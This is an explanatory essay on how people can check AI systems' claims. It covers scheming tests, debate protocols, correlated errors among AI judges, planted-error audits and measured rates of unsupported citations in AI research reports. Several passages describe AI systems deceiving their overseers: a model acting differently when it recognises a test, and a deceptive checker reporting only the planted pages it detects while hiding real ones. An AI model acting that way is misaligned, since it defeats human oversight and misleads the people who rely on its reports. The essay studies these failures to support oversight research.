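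Sampling a model's behavior tells us less than sampling crows to learn their color, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* compares this to Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while professional cycling was cracking down on drugs, but had hidden his drug use with unusual sophistication. The sample also comes from the past, when people were in control. Cold Takes calls this the King Lear problem, since it is hard to learn how someone will treat you once they have power over you from how they behave before they have it.

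The direct test would be to give the model power and see what happens. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct tests and safe ones. Giving a new drug to patients is informative but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may give misleading results. Developers who want a model to make money can move gradually from a virtual trading account to a real one. The researcher doubts that safety research can proceed as gradually, because nobody can release a misaligned superhuman system, observe the catastrophe and then correct the design.

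Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and somebody has to judge how strong the combined evidence is. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each find evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Suppose each study has a 30% chance of clearing a scheming model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would clear it is about six in a million. Now suppose all ten share an assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case every study would clear any model. The chance that all ten are wrong about a scheming model rises to about 10%.

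People could check every number and citation in the ten papers and still miss the mistake, which is treating the papers as independent. An AI system could simplify the judgement by picking out the few most important papers, but then people would depend on its choice.

### Costly tests and missing tests

Claims can be hard to check for different reasons. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on which answers are right, and fuzzy if there are no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, although they would struggle to define one. Checking is harder when human judgement is systematically wrong, as it was when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether.

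*Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on testing AI systems, adds that a task may be fuzzy because its goal is unclear, or because success is hard to check even when everyone understands the goal. The table separates these and other difficulties for claims an AI system might make.

| What makes the claim hard to check | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | Every statement in this 300-page report is accurate | Enough hours of checking |
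| Missing comparison | A change in training caused the model to lie | Training the model again without the change, several times |
| Delay | The next model will find security holes that people have missed | Waiting for the next model |
| Danger | A superhuman model would not seize power if it could | Only a test that might itself be the disaster |
| Unclear goal | This summary is fair to both sides | Agreement about what fairness requires |
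| No accepted method | An AI system can be wronged | Nobody knows |

People can settle the claims about accuracy, causes and forecasts with enough money or patience. Wei notes that some essays take longer to fact-check than to write, and cites Brandolini's law, that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. An AI system can write a report with 200 factual statements in minutes, but checking it at six minutes a statement would take 20 hours. Still, the checker knows what to do and when the job is finished, and several people could share it.

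Causes are harder to check when nobody can repeat the event. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 people who build it do their parts correctly, and it fails at its one launch. A worker who made one component can't tell whether that component was at fault without a large and expensive investigation. Public inquiries into AI incidents may face the same difficulty, since a complete log records what happened at each step but not what would have happened if one step had gone differently.

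A forecast can be clearly tested, but the result may come too late. If a government must decide this month whether to allow a model's release, it can't wait two years to learn whether a forecast of the damage was right. It can look at the forecaster's record on earlier questions, but that record is only indirect evidence about this forecast.

Philosophical claims may have no test. Wei Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists problems in AI risk that Dai has tried to make clear to himself, researchers and policymakers. They include decision theory (how a rational agent should choose), metaethics (what moral claims mean and whether any are true) and metaphilosophy (what philosophy is and how it can make progress). A person can check whether an argument about the moral status of AI systems quotes its sources correctly and whether its steps are valid. But philosophers may still disagree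 about the premises, and no document or computation will settle the disagreement. Readers then have little to go on except how convincing the argument feels, the kind of poor signal that worries Forethought.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

People can fail to find the error in an argument even when its steps are short and clear. To plan debates between AI systems, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano studied debates in which people defended right and wrong answers to physics questions before a human judge. They report in *Debate update* (2020) that the person defending the wrong answer could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the faulty step. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

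Suppose someone wants to argue that 1,022,117 is prime. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 1,011. So they make ten statements that cover every possible factor up to 1,010: no number from 2 to 101 divides it, no number from 102 to 202 divides it, and so on, up to the range from 910 to 1,010. If all ten were true, the number would be prime. Nine are true, but the last is false because 1,009 divides 1,022,117. Someone who checks one statement at random has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

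Anyone can check all ten statements in this case, but not when the number is as large as RSA-2048, which has 617 digits. A fast test can prove that RSA-2048 isn't prime without revealing its factors. An opponent who runs it knows that one of the statements must be false but can't say which, because anyone who could always tell which range held a factor could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range. The person making the argument doesn't know either. With a thousand ranges, even a checker who could somehow test 100 of them would miss the false statement nine times in ten.

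Barnes and Christiano, who use a version of this example, don't think it would fool a judge. The opponent could explain that factoring is hard, so nobody should expect to find the false statement. The physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, including puzzles about icebergs and a ball on a string. They saw no obvious way to tell such arguments from honest ones.

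Honest arguments were long too. Two had about 30 steps each before they were half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Few people can tell whether they are 96% or 99% sure of something, but the difference matters in a long argument. If all 30 steps must hold and their errors are independent, 99% confidence in each step gives 74% confidence in the conclusion, while 96% gives only 29%.

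Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can still trust an argument if it is short enough for a checker to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. The evidence on the NIST seeds was robust, because reproducing any one of the five would have practically ruled out coincidence. An argument that a model has no hidden goals, based on thousands of experiments taken together, may be neither short nor robust.

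They also think experts are justified in being 90% confident of many more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step, since experts rely on concepts and experience that laypeople lack. A public that accepted only what it could check would therefore reject many true conclusions as well as false ones.

### What this position concedes, and what would weaken it

Wentworth gives almost no chance that Christiano is right about checking being easy in general. But he gives a significant chance that people will succeed in handing most alignment work to AI systems, although he doesn't expect it to usually work. His argument counts against conclusions that something is safe, fair or free of faults, but not against a genuine transcript of a lie or two factors of a number.

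Better methods of organising debate would weaken the argument from obfuscation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, design rules under which an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one. The rules accept an argument only if small changes in the probabilities of its steps would not change the conclusion, so they reject some correct arguments. This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters. The paper's main theorem was wrong in an earlier version, and three of its authors found and corrected the error. This is some evidence that experts can miss a flaw in a proof and find it later.

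Experiments could test the disagreement more directly. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use AI to hide errors in a set of research papers while another team tries to catch them with AI help. They also suggest giving non-experts questions that experts can already answer reliably, to see which methods bring the non-experts closest to the right answers. If ordinary checkers reliably found errors designed to escape them, Wentworth's adversary would seem much less of a threat. If they recognised the errors only after someone pointed them out, his commenter would be right that individual flaws are easy to confirm, but people would still have no good way to check a claim that no flaws remain.

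## The case for letting AI systems share the checking

If people recognise many errors only after someone points them out, they need help finding them. The third position gives that job to AI systems, which would search a report, an archive or a piece of software for flaws. People would then rule on the flaws the systems raised. Under this arrangement, called delegated checking, AI systems do most of the checking and people check only part of that work.

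Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that AI can help people check work. So much software has bugs because people are not very good at finding them. But if a language model tells a programmer that a particular line fails on a particular input, the programmer can confirm it by trying that input. Like Christiano, Leike thinks evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields, though he grants exceptions in cryptography. Letting AI help with checking depends only on the narrower claim that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.

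Leike's evidence came from an experiment in which people looked for flaws in summaries. They found more flaws when researchers gave them critiques written by a language model, whether the summary was written by an AI system, by a person, or by a person who had deliberately added a subtle flaw. Leike described the improvement as modest.

He hopes to build on this in steps. People would train an assistant on tasks they can judge unaided, then use it to judge harder tasks, and then train a better assistant on those. He thinks even one step would help a lot, because it would cover all research whose flaws people can confirm once someone points them out. After a few steps, though, the assistant does work that nobody can evaluate directly, and it becomes hard to know when to trust it.

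### A debate, step by step

A lone critic may raise false alarms or miss the main problem. In AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a large change to a company's software, which one system has written and the other reviews:

1. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input.
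2. The author traces the function on that input and defends the value.
3. The reviewer attacks one step of the trace, a call to a library of ready-made code, and claims that the library behaves differently.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the one in the documentation.
6. A person looks up the version.

The person settles the dispute without understanding the rest of the software. Training rewards the winner, and the reviewer can attack any step, so the author does best by making only claims that would survive an attack.

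In theory, the judge of a debate needs to read very little of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of *s* elementary parts can answer a question, inspecting log₂(*s*) + 3 bits of the debate is enough for the judge. This is about 23 bits for a million parts and 33 for a billion. The result assumes that the debaters always find the best reply.

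Debate would also give the journalist more than "none found". One system would defend the claim that the archive contains no deception, and the other would win by producing a page that shows some. The journalist could read any page it produced. If it produced none, that would be evidence for the claim, but only to the extent that the second system was capable of finding such a page and really tried.

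### What prover-estimator debate adds

Debate in this form fails against obfuscated arguments, such as the claim that none of a thousand ranges contains a factor of RSA-2048. The opponent has to attack one range, and will almost certainly pick one that contains no factor.

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025, the prover still splits its claim into smaller ones. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to attack any of them. The prover must then pick one of these claims and say whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. The prover gains if the estimate was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

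In the factoring case, the estimator can say that exactly one of the thousand statements is false and that each has a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which one is false either, so it can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable. When nobody can find the flaw, the prover now loses, whereas the estimator lost under the old rules.

The guarantee has two parts, which rest on different assumptions. An honest estimator can match a dishonest prover if it has enough extra computing power. The extra power needed grows quickly with the number of claims in each split. One factor in the bound is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The result holds only on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover could still win on a few.

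An honest prover can win only if it can answer every smaller claim it makes and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't change the conclusion much. Both parts of the guarantee assume that the person at the end rules correctly and that training has taught the systems to play well.

In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on this. Under its rules, the opponent either disputes one of the smaller claims or objects that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose the question is whether most papers in a field support some conclusion, and a debater falsely says that two-thirds do. If the true share is half or less, at least a quarter of the papers the debater counts as supportive are not, so checking one at random exposes the lie at least one time in four. If the debater instead says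 that 50 out of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, the opponent can win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

Li and colleagues proved that honesty is then the best strategy on each question, whatever the other side does. They also proved that no other rules could do much better on these problems without assuming something about how human judgement works.

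The stability condition excludes the claim the journalist most wants to check, that no page in this archive shows deception. This claim is as sensitive as a claim can be, because one page out of a million would overturn it. If the opponent can find such a page, an ordinary debate is enough. If neither system can find one, the journalist cannot accept the claim on this argument under the rules. This keeps the journalist from wrongly clearing the archive, but it also means rejecting the claim when it is true.

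### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early debate experiments, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. A 2024 study using AI judges found that, when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly.

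Two newer studies tested people on claims they already had beliefs about. Both compared debate with consultancy, where researchers assign a single AI adviser an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In each session, a participant gave a first answer, questioned either AI debaters or a lone AI adviser over three rounds, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The debaters and the adviser were all copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

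Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a false belief about the topic. Those in the debate group read one exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy took three short turns.

| Study | Kind of help | Correct before | Correct after |
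|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both studies, but it left many judges wrong. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so 57.6% is a poor score even though it is a large improvement. Confidence was some guide to accuracy, since 75% of the judgements people made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were correct, but only about a quarter of all judgements reached that level of confidence. The group votes came from recombining individual answers. When people discussed the debate with each other, they did no better than before.

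The lone adviser is also a weak comparison, since it argues for the wrong answer half the time. A harder comparison would give people the same amount of time with the source documents and no AI system, but neither study did this. The adviser results still show what one-sided help does. In Rahman and colleagues' study, only 49% of judges who started with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued for the wrong one, while 75% of judges who started with the wrong answer changed their minds when it argued for the right one. People who rely on one persuasive system therefore depend heavily on its honesty, and adding an opponent reduces that dependence.

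Debate between AI systems can still mislead a judge, who may respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, padding, fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. Taken together, these tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the right suspect. The researchers had kept only the rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so average debates may be less vulnerable. But training a system to win debates would select for persuasive speeches in much the same way.

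A full debate may not be necessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments with AI judges on programming and logic problems. A critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested what it said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. If the same is true of people, delegated checking could be reduced to one answer, one critique and one human ruling.

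### Who checks the checkers?

The obvious objection is that the critic is also an AI system, so the circularity problem returns. Forethought calls this a regress problem and asks how anyone could ensure that subtle errors in the first AI judges shrink rather than compound as later systems build on them. Leike raises the more serious possibility that a system might be better than its trainers at telling which tasks they can evaluate, and behave well only on those.

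The objection is much stronger when a critic reports no problem than when it reports one, because a person can check a reported problem. If the critic doesn't flag a page that shows a lie, no dispute arises and nobody is asked to review the page. Delegated checking therefore has to give people some reason to trust a critic that reports nothing. Its defenders suggest three measures: using models from different developers, planting errors to test the critic, and having people settle every dispute.

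### Checkers from different developers

Suppose a batch of reports contains 1,000 errors and two checkers each miss 10% of them. If their misses are independent, the second checker will catch 90% of the 100 errors the first one missed, and about 10 will get through. If they miss exactly the same errors, all 100 will get through.

Studies have found that current models' mistakes are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, on one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Both that study and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more.

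In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel of AI models provides. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

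With a correlation of 0.39, about 4.5% of the errors would get past both checkers in the example (0.1 × 0.1, plus 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 45 in every 1,000. The second checker may well be worth adding, but it would roughly halve the number of errors that one checker misses rather than cut it to a tenth.

Choosing different developers made little difference. Models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Kohli estimates from pooled answers, not real panels, that panels of people are about twice as independent. Some of his questions are also ambiguous, so a few of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the majority.

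Errors are also harder for a checker to catch when the writer is more capable. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check each other's answers. One large model rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by a weak model but only 17% of those written by a strong one. The weak model's wrong solutions often contradicted themselves, while the strong model's were internally consistent. A more capable checker helped little when the writer was strong. These models are now old, but how the writer compares with the checker matters more here than how capable either one is.

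Giving the checkers a trusted text to check against did reduce the mistakes they shared. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) altered true statements by changing a number or swapping a name, then asked three small models whether each statement was true. The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the altered numbers that a stronger model could detect, about three times as many as independent errors would produce. When the same judges also received a trusted reference text, they never all accepted a false statement. On contradicted scientific claims, unanimous mistakes fell from 10 in 190 to none.

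This was close to a best case, because the claims were short and the references bore directly on them. The judges also accepted more self-contradictory claims when they had a reference (14%, against about 1% without), perhaps because they compared the claim with the text and paid less attention to the claim's logic. Still, the result supports a division of labour in which AI systems compare claims with documents that people can also open.

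### Planted errors

People can plant errors in work to measure how much a checker misses. Leike recommends a randomised trial in which researchers take an answer to a real question and make a second version with a flaw in it. Each evaluator sees only one version, with or without an AI assistant, and looks for flaws. Because the researchers know where the planted flaw is, they can tell whether the assistant helped, even on work too hard for them to judge as a whole.

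The same method could give the journalist a reason to believe a report that no deception was found, because it estimates how often the AI reader misses deceptive pages. Suppose colleagues add 100 invented pages of deception to the archive, and the AI reports 95 of them and no other pages. If real deceptive pages are about as hard to spot as the invented ones, the AI had roughly a 5% chance of missing each one.

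That estimate depends on the planted errors resembling the real ones. Leike acknowledged that the flaws people had written for the summary experiment may have been easy to find. An audience member pointed out that a checker might learn to spot signs that someone had altered a text, without understanding what was wrong with it. Leike agreed that such signs could be hard to remove.

How well a judge catches one kind of error may also be a poor guide to how well it catches another. Zhou and Lin's three judges looked safe without references when the false claims in the test contradicted themselves, but they accepted 43% of the false claims when the researchers used altered numbers instead.

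Deception is the hardest case, because a deceptive reader could get an excellent score by reporting only the pages it recognised as invented. It might recognise an invented page by its style, or because the events on it appear in no other log. People planting pages would therefore need to make them hard to distinguish from real ones, perhaps by copying real incidents from elsewhere and changing the surrounding records to match. If the reader can't tell which pages are tests, it would risk a bad score on the planted pages by hiding the real ones.

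### Human rulings at the end of a dispute

A human ruling stops the regress if the person can check the disputed point without trusting either system, for example by looking up a software version. The judges in the COVID-19 study often had to decide instead which of two well-cited arguments sounded better, and almost a third of their final answers were wrong. So the dispute has to narrow to something like a page, a number or a test result, and the person has to look at it.

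The group votes in Carro and colleagues' experiment suggest that it helps to have several people rule on the same point. It helps less if a trick of presentation sways them all in the same direction. People also rule only on the points that the systems dispute, so if two systems both miss a problem, or both have a reason not to raise it, even the most careful judge won't hear about it.

### Adding to human checking or replacing it

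There will be pressure to drop the human judge. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges told to imitate particular people reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, against 70.1% for the human judges. Carro and colleagues got less encouraging results, with debate raising GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowering that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Even so, an organisation that cares about average accuracy will sometimes find an AI judge both more accurate and cheaper, but average accuracy doesn't measure whether the judge and the debaters would hide the same thing.

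Delegated checking could also replace human checking without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a set of reports contains 100 planted errors. An AI checker finds 90, and people working alone find 40, including 4 of the 10 that the AI checker misses. If people confirm what the checker flags and also keep looking for themselves, they end up with 94, but if they check only what it flags, they end up with 90. Both totals are far better than 40, so researchers who counted only the total might call either a success. But in the second case, people have stopped finding the errors that the AI system can't or won't report.

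An experiment could tell the two apart by focusing on those ten errors. Researchers would plant flaws that an AI checker is known to miss, along with others they had instructed it to conceal, and give the same reports to people with and without its help, allowing both groups equal time. If the people with help found as many of these flaws as the people without it, delegated checking would be adding to human checking. If they found fewer, it would be replacing human checking, and the checker's silence would be leading them to overlook the errors that most needed a person.

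## Do cited sources support what AI reports say?

People who check an AI report, alone or with an AI critic, usually start with its citations. But a system can cite a source it hasn't read or has misread, and the sentence citing it will look no different. The proposal therefore depends on citation support, which is whether a cited source says what the sentence citing it claims. Several research groups have measured this since 2025, and their results differ widely across systems and methods.

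### How a research agent writes a cited report

A research agent is an AI system that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines the parts of three open-source agents, each made of several AI models that pass text to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a searcher retrieves pages and copies or summarises passages from them. A researcher turns these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report.

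A claim can change or lose its correct citation at every handover. Suppose a web page reports that a drug helped 40 of 100 patients under 50. The searcher's summary may leave out the age limit. The researcher may merge the result with one from another study and cite only the second study. The orchestrator then writes that the drug helps 40% of patients and cites a page that doesn't support the claim.

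Only 3.8% of the passages that AI-Q's searcher copied from a single page had problems. Its summaries of several pages had mistakes in 62% of the sentences tested, and the researcher's notes had mistakes in 71%. In AI-Q's finished reports, 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them, compared with 28.5% and 7.1% for the other two agents. The agent with the lowest score ran on a small open model and often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

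An unsupported sentence may still be true. In about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, the agent's own material did not support the claim. In the rest, the material supported the claim, but the citations were missing or incomplete. These assessments came from an AI judge, which agreed with human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

Some of these errors are easy to reduce. On a larger set of questions, Hirsch and colleagues raised AI-Q's support rate from 64.5% to about 70% by giving the orchestrator the copied passages instead of the researcher's notes. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked equally well.

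The search itself causes another kind of error. Search tools often rank texts by how similar they are to the query, and Rasheed and colleagues point out that this similarity depends little on what a text concludes. A search for evidence that a treatment relieves a symptom may return a study that mentions both but found no effect.

### Invented sources and dead links

The easiest failure to notice is a source that doesn't exist. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. In 55.4% of the answers, the title matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer half the time, and 21.3%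 of the references it did give were invented.

These rates may overstate the problem in ordinary use. In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was itself a published fabrication, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name.

Searching for the title catches most invented citations, but it misses some other errors. Even when the title was real and the identifier led to the right paper, the author list was wrong almost half the time. Typically the first author was correct and the model had made up the rest. Some real titles came with the identifier of an unrelated paper. For example, a heart disease study was cited with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. A careful checker therefore confirms that the title, authors and identifier all belong to the same paper.

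Peer review does not reliably catch invented references. In an earlier audit of published biomedical papers, Topaz and other researchers flagged thousands of suspected cases. In one paper on urinary surgery, they flagged 18 of the 30 references.

Systems with web search still invent sources, though less often. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open. They looked up each of these in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to separate invented links from pages that had gone offline. Between 3% and 13% of all links did not open and had no archived copy, and they counted these as invented.

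About 10% of the links from OpenAI's research agent were dead, but roughly two-thirds of those had once led to a real page, which a reader can often still find in the archive. A missing copy suggests but doesn't prove that the page never existed, because the archive never saved many real pages.

Software can help models fix most broken links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of broken links fell from 5–16% to below 1%, although the program couldn't classify another 10–20% because of paywalls and blocked requests. The experiment did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims, and an error is harder to notice when a model replaces a dead link with a working but irrelevant one.

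### Working links to pages that do not support the claim

A citation can link to a working page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim, and a reader can only find this out by reading the page. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had 14 models write reports with citations on 130 research questions from two existing collections, BrowseComp and *DeepResearch Bench* (2025). A program split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations and fetched the cited pages.

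For each pair of sentence and page, a program then tested whether the link opened. An AI judge decided whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The table gives the results for seven of the eleven commercial models.

| Model | Link opens | Same topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
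| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For each of the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported between 39% and 77% of claims, depending on the model. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the cited pages supported fewer than half of its claims, so someone who only checked that the links opened would have found nothing wrong. For the three open models, cited pages supported between 24% and 51% of claims, and most of these models' attempts did not produce a properly cited report.

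Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls (searches and page visits) two of the models could make. The cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims with two calls, 46% with ten and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell more slowly, from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models become overloaded and mix up facts from different pages.

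If more searching makes citations worse, that is a problem for the proposal, because people want AI systems to search where they can't search themselves. But a report based on two searches may also contain fewer and simpler claims, which are easier to support.

The samples also seem small. At 70 tool calls, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.9% for topic and 61.7% for support, which matches 46 and 29 out of 47 citations. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 points. GPT-5.4's fall of 62 points is too large to be due to chance, but much of Claude's fall of 22 points could be.

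Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a related effect in newer models. He asked 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents, giving each model either only the relevant files or the whole collection. With the whole collection, accuracy fell from 89% to 78% for Anthropic's Fable 5, from 83% to 79% for GPT-5.6 and from 85% to 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test scored answers, not citations, but it suggests that models are less reliable when given irrelevant material, which makes up most of a journalist's archive.

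### How much weight the 39% to 77% can bear

Several choices in *Cited but Not Verified* lower its support rates. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left it uncertain. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even those it was not meant to support. The topic test used only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the support test did the same, it would have failed claims whose evidence came later on the page.

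The judge is another weak point, because Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements but do not report how often it agreed with people. The number of questions is also unclear. Every model's rate of producing a cited report is a multiple of one-thirtieth, so each model probably answered about 30 questions, not 130. All the researchers work for the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, which may benefit if clients think AI reports need professional checking.

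The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much of a report is true, but a better one to how often readers will find its claims on the cited pages. A reader who can't find a claim there has no evidence for it, even if it is true and another page proves it.

### Why other audits get different figures

Two other audits help show how much the figures depend on what researchers count. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to public search and research tools in August 2025. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies, using only a fixed set of official filings for each memo.

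| Audit | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | The cited page supports the sentence | 39–77% (commercial models) |
| Venkit and colleagues | The cited page supports the statement | 31–79% (research tools and GPT-5 search) |
| Hirsch and colleagues | A sentence that needs a citation has one that supports it | 7–59% |
| Luo and colleagues | The company's filings do not contradict the claim | 98–99% |

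The low figures from Hirsch and colleagues come partly from counting sentences instead of citations. Suppose a report makes ten claims but has only four citations, three of which support their sentences. Then 75% of its citations are right, but only 30% of its claims have support. *DREAM* (2026) gave two open-source agents citation scores close to zero, mainly because they hardly ever cited anything, which an audit of existing citations alone would have missed.

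The high figures from Luo and colleagues come from a much easier test, in which a claim passes unless the filings contradict it. Of the claims with something factual to check, their verifier fully confirmed only 41% to 59% and partly confirmed most of the others. By a strict standard, the memos would look about as bad as the reports in *Cited but Not Verified*, even though these agents already had the right documents.

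A low error rate per claim can also leave many documents with errors. The filings contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims, but memos contained about 50 claims each, and 37% to 41% of the memos had at least one that was wrong. One memo stated in three places that Home Depot had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, when the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. A third of the errors by Codex, OpenAI's agent, were false claims that something had not been disclosed. Such a claim covers every document in the bundle, so no single cited page can support it.

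Human reviewers confirmed 94% of a sample of the contradictions. The paper also describes an audit of the claims the verifier confirmed but leaves the results blank, so those confirmations deserve less trust.

*DeepTRACE* also has problems. Its AI judge's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with those of human reviewers, and it left out the roughly 15% of sources that its software couldn't read. It gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. It also reports that 58% of the citations in Perplexity's research mode were accurate but 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support in any listed source, which is possible only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements.

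Some benchmarks don't separately measure whether cited sources support a report's claims. *DRACO* (2026), from the AI search company Perplexity, grades reports against experts' criteria for accuracy, breadth, presentation and citation quality. The citation quality grade can't be converted into a share of supported claims. Perplexity's own system ranked first on the benchmark.

Even when a system works from a closed collection of evidence, it can produce many valid citations and still make claims that the evidence doesn't support. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) had models write reports on the contents of phones. In one case, Gemini produced 168 valid citations out of the 189 required, and Qwen produced 145. Across all the reports, though, 27% of Gemini's claims lacked support, compared with 20% of Qwen's.

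### Results on the newest models

AI models have improved since these audits began, so the older figures may no longer apply. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) graded reports by nine systems on 40 tasks. OpenAI's research agent running GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100 for evidence, Claude's research mode with Opus 5 scored 70, and Google's agent with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46.

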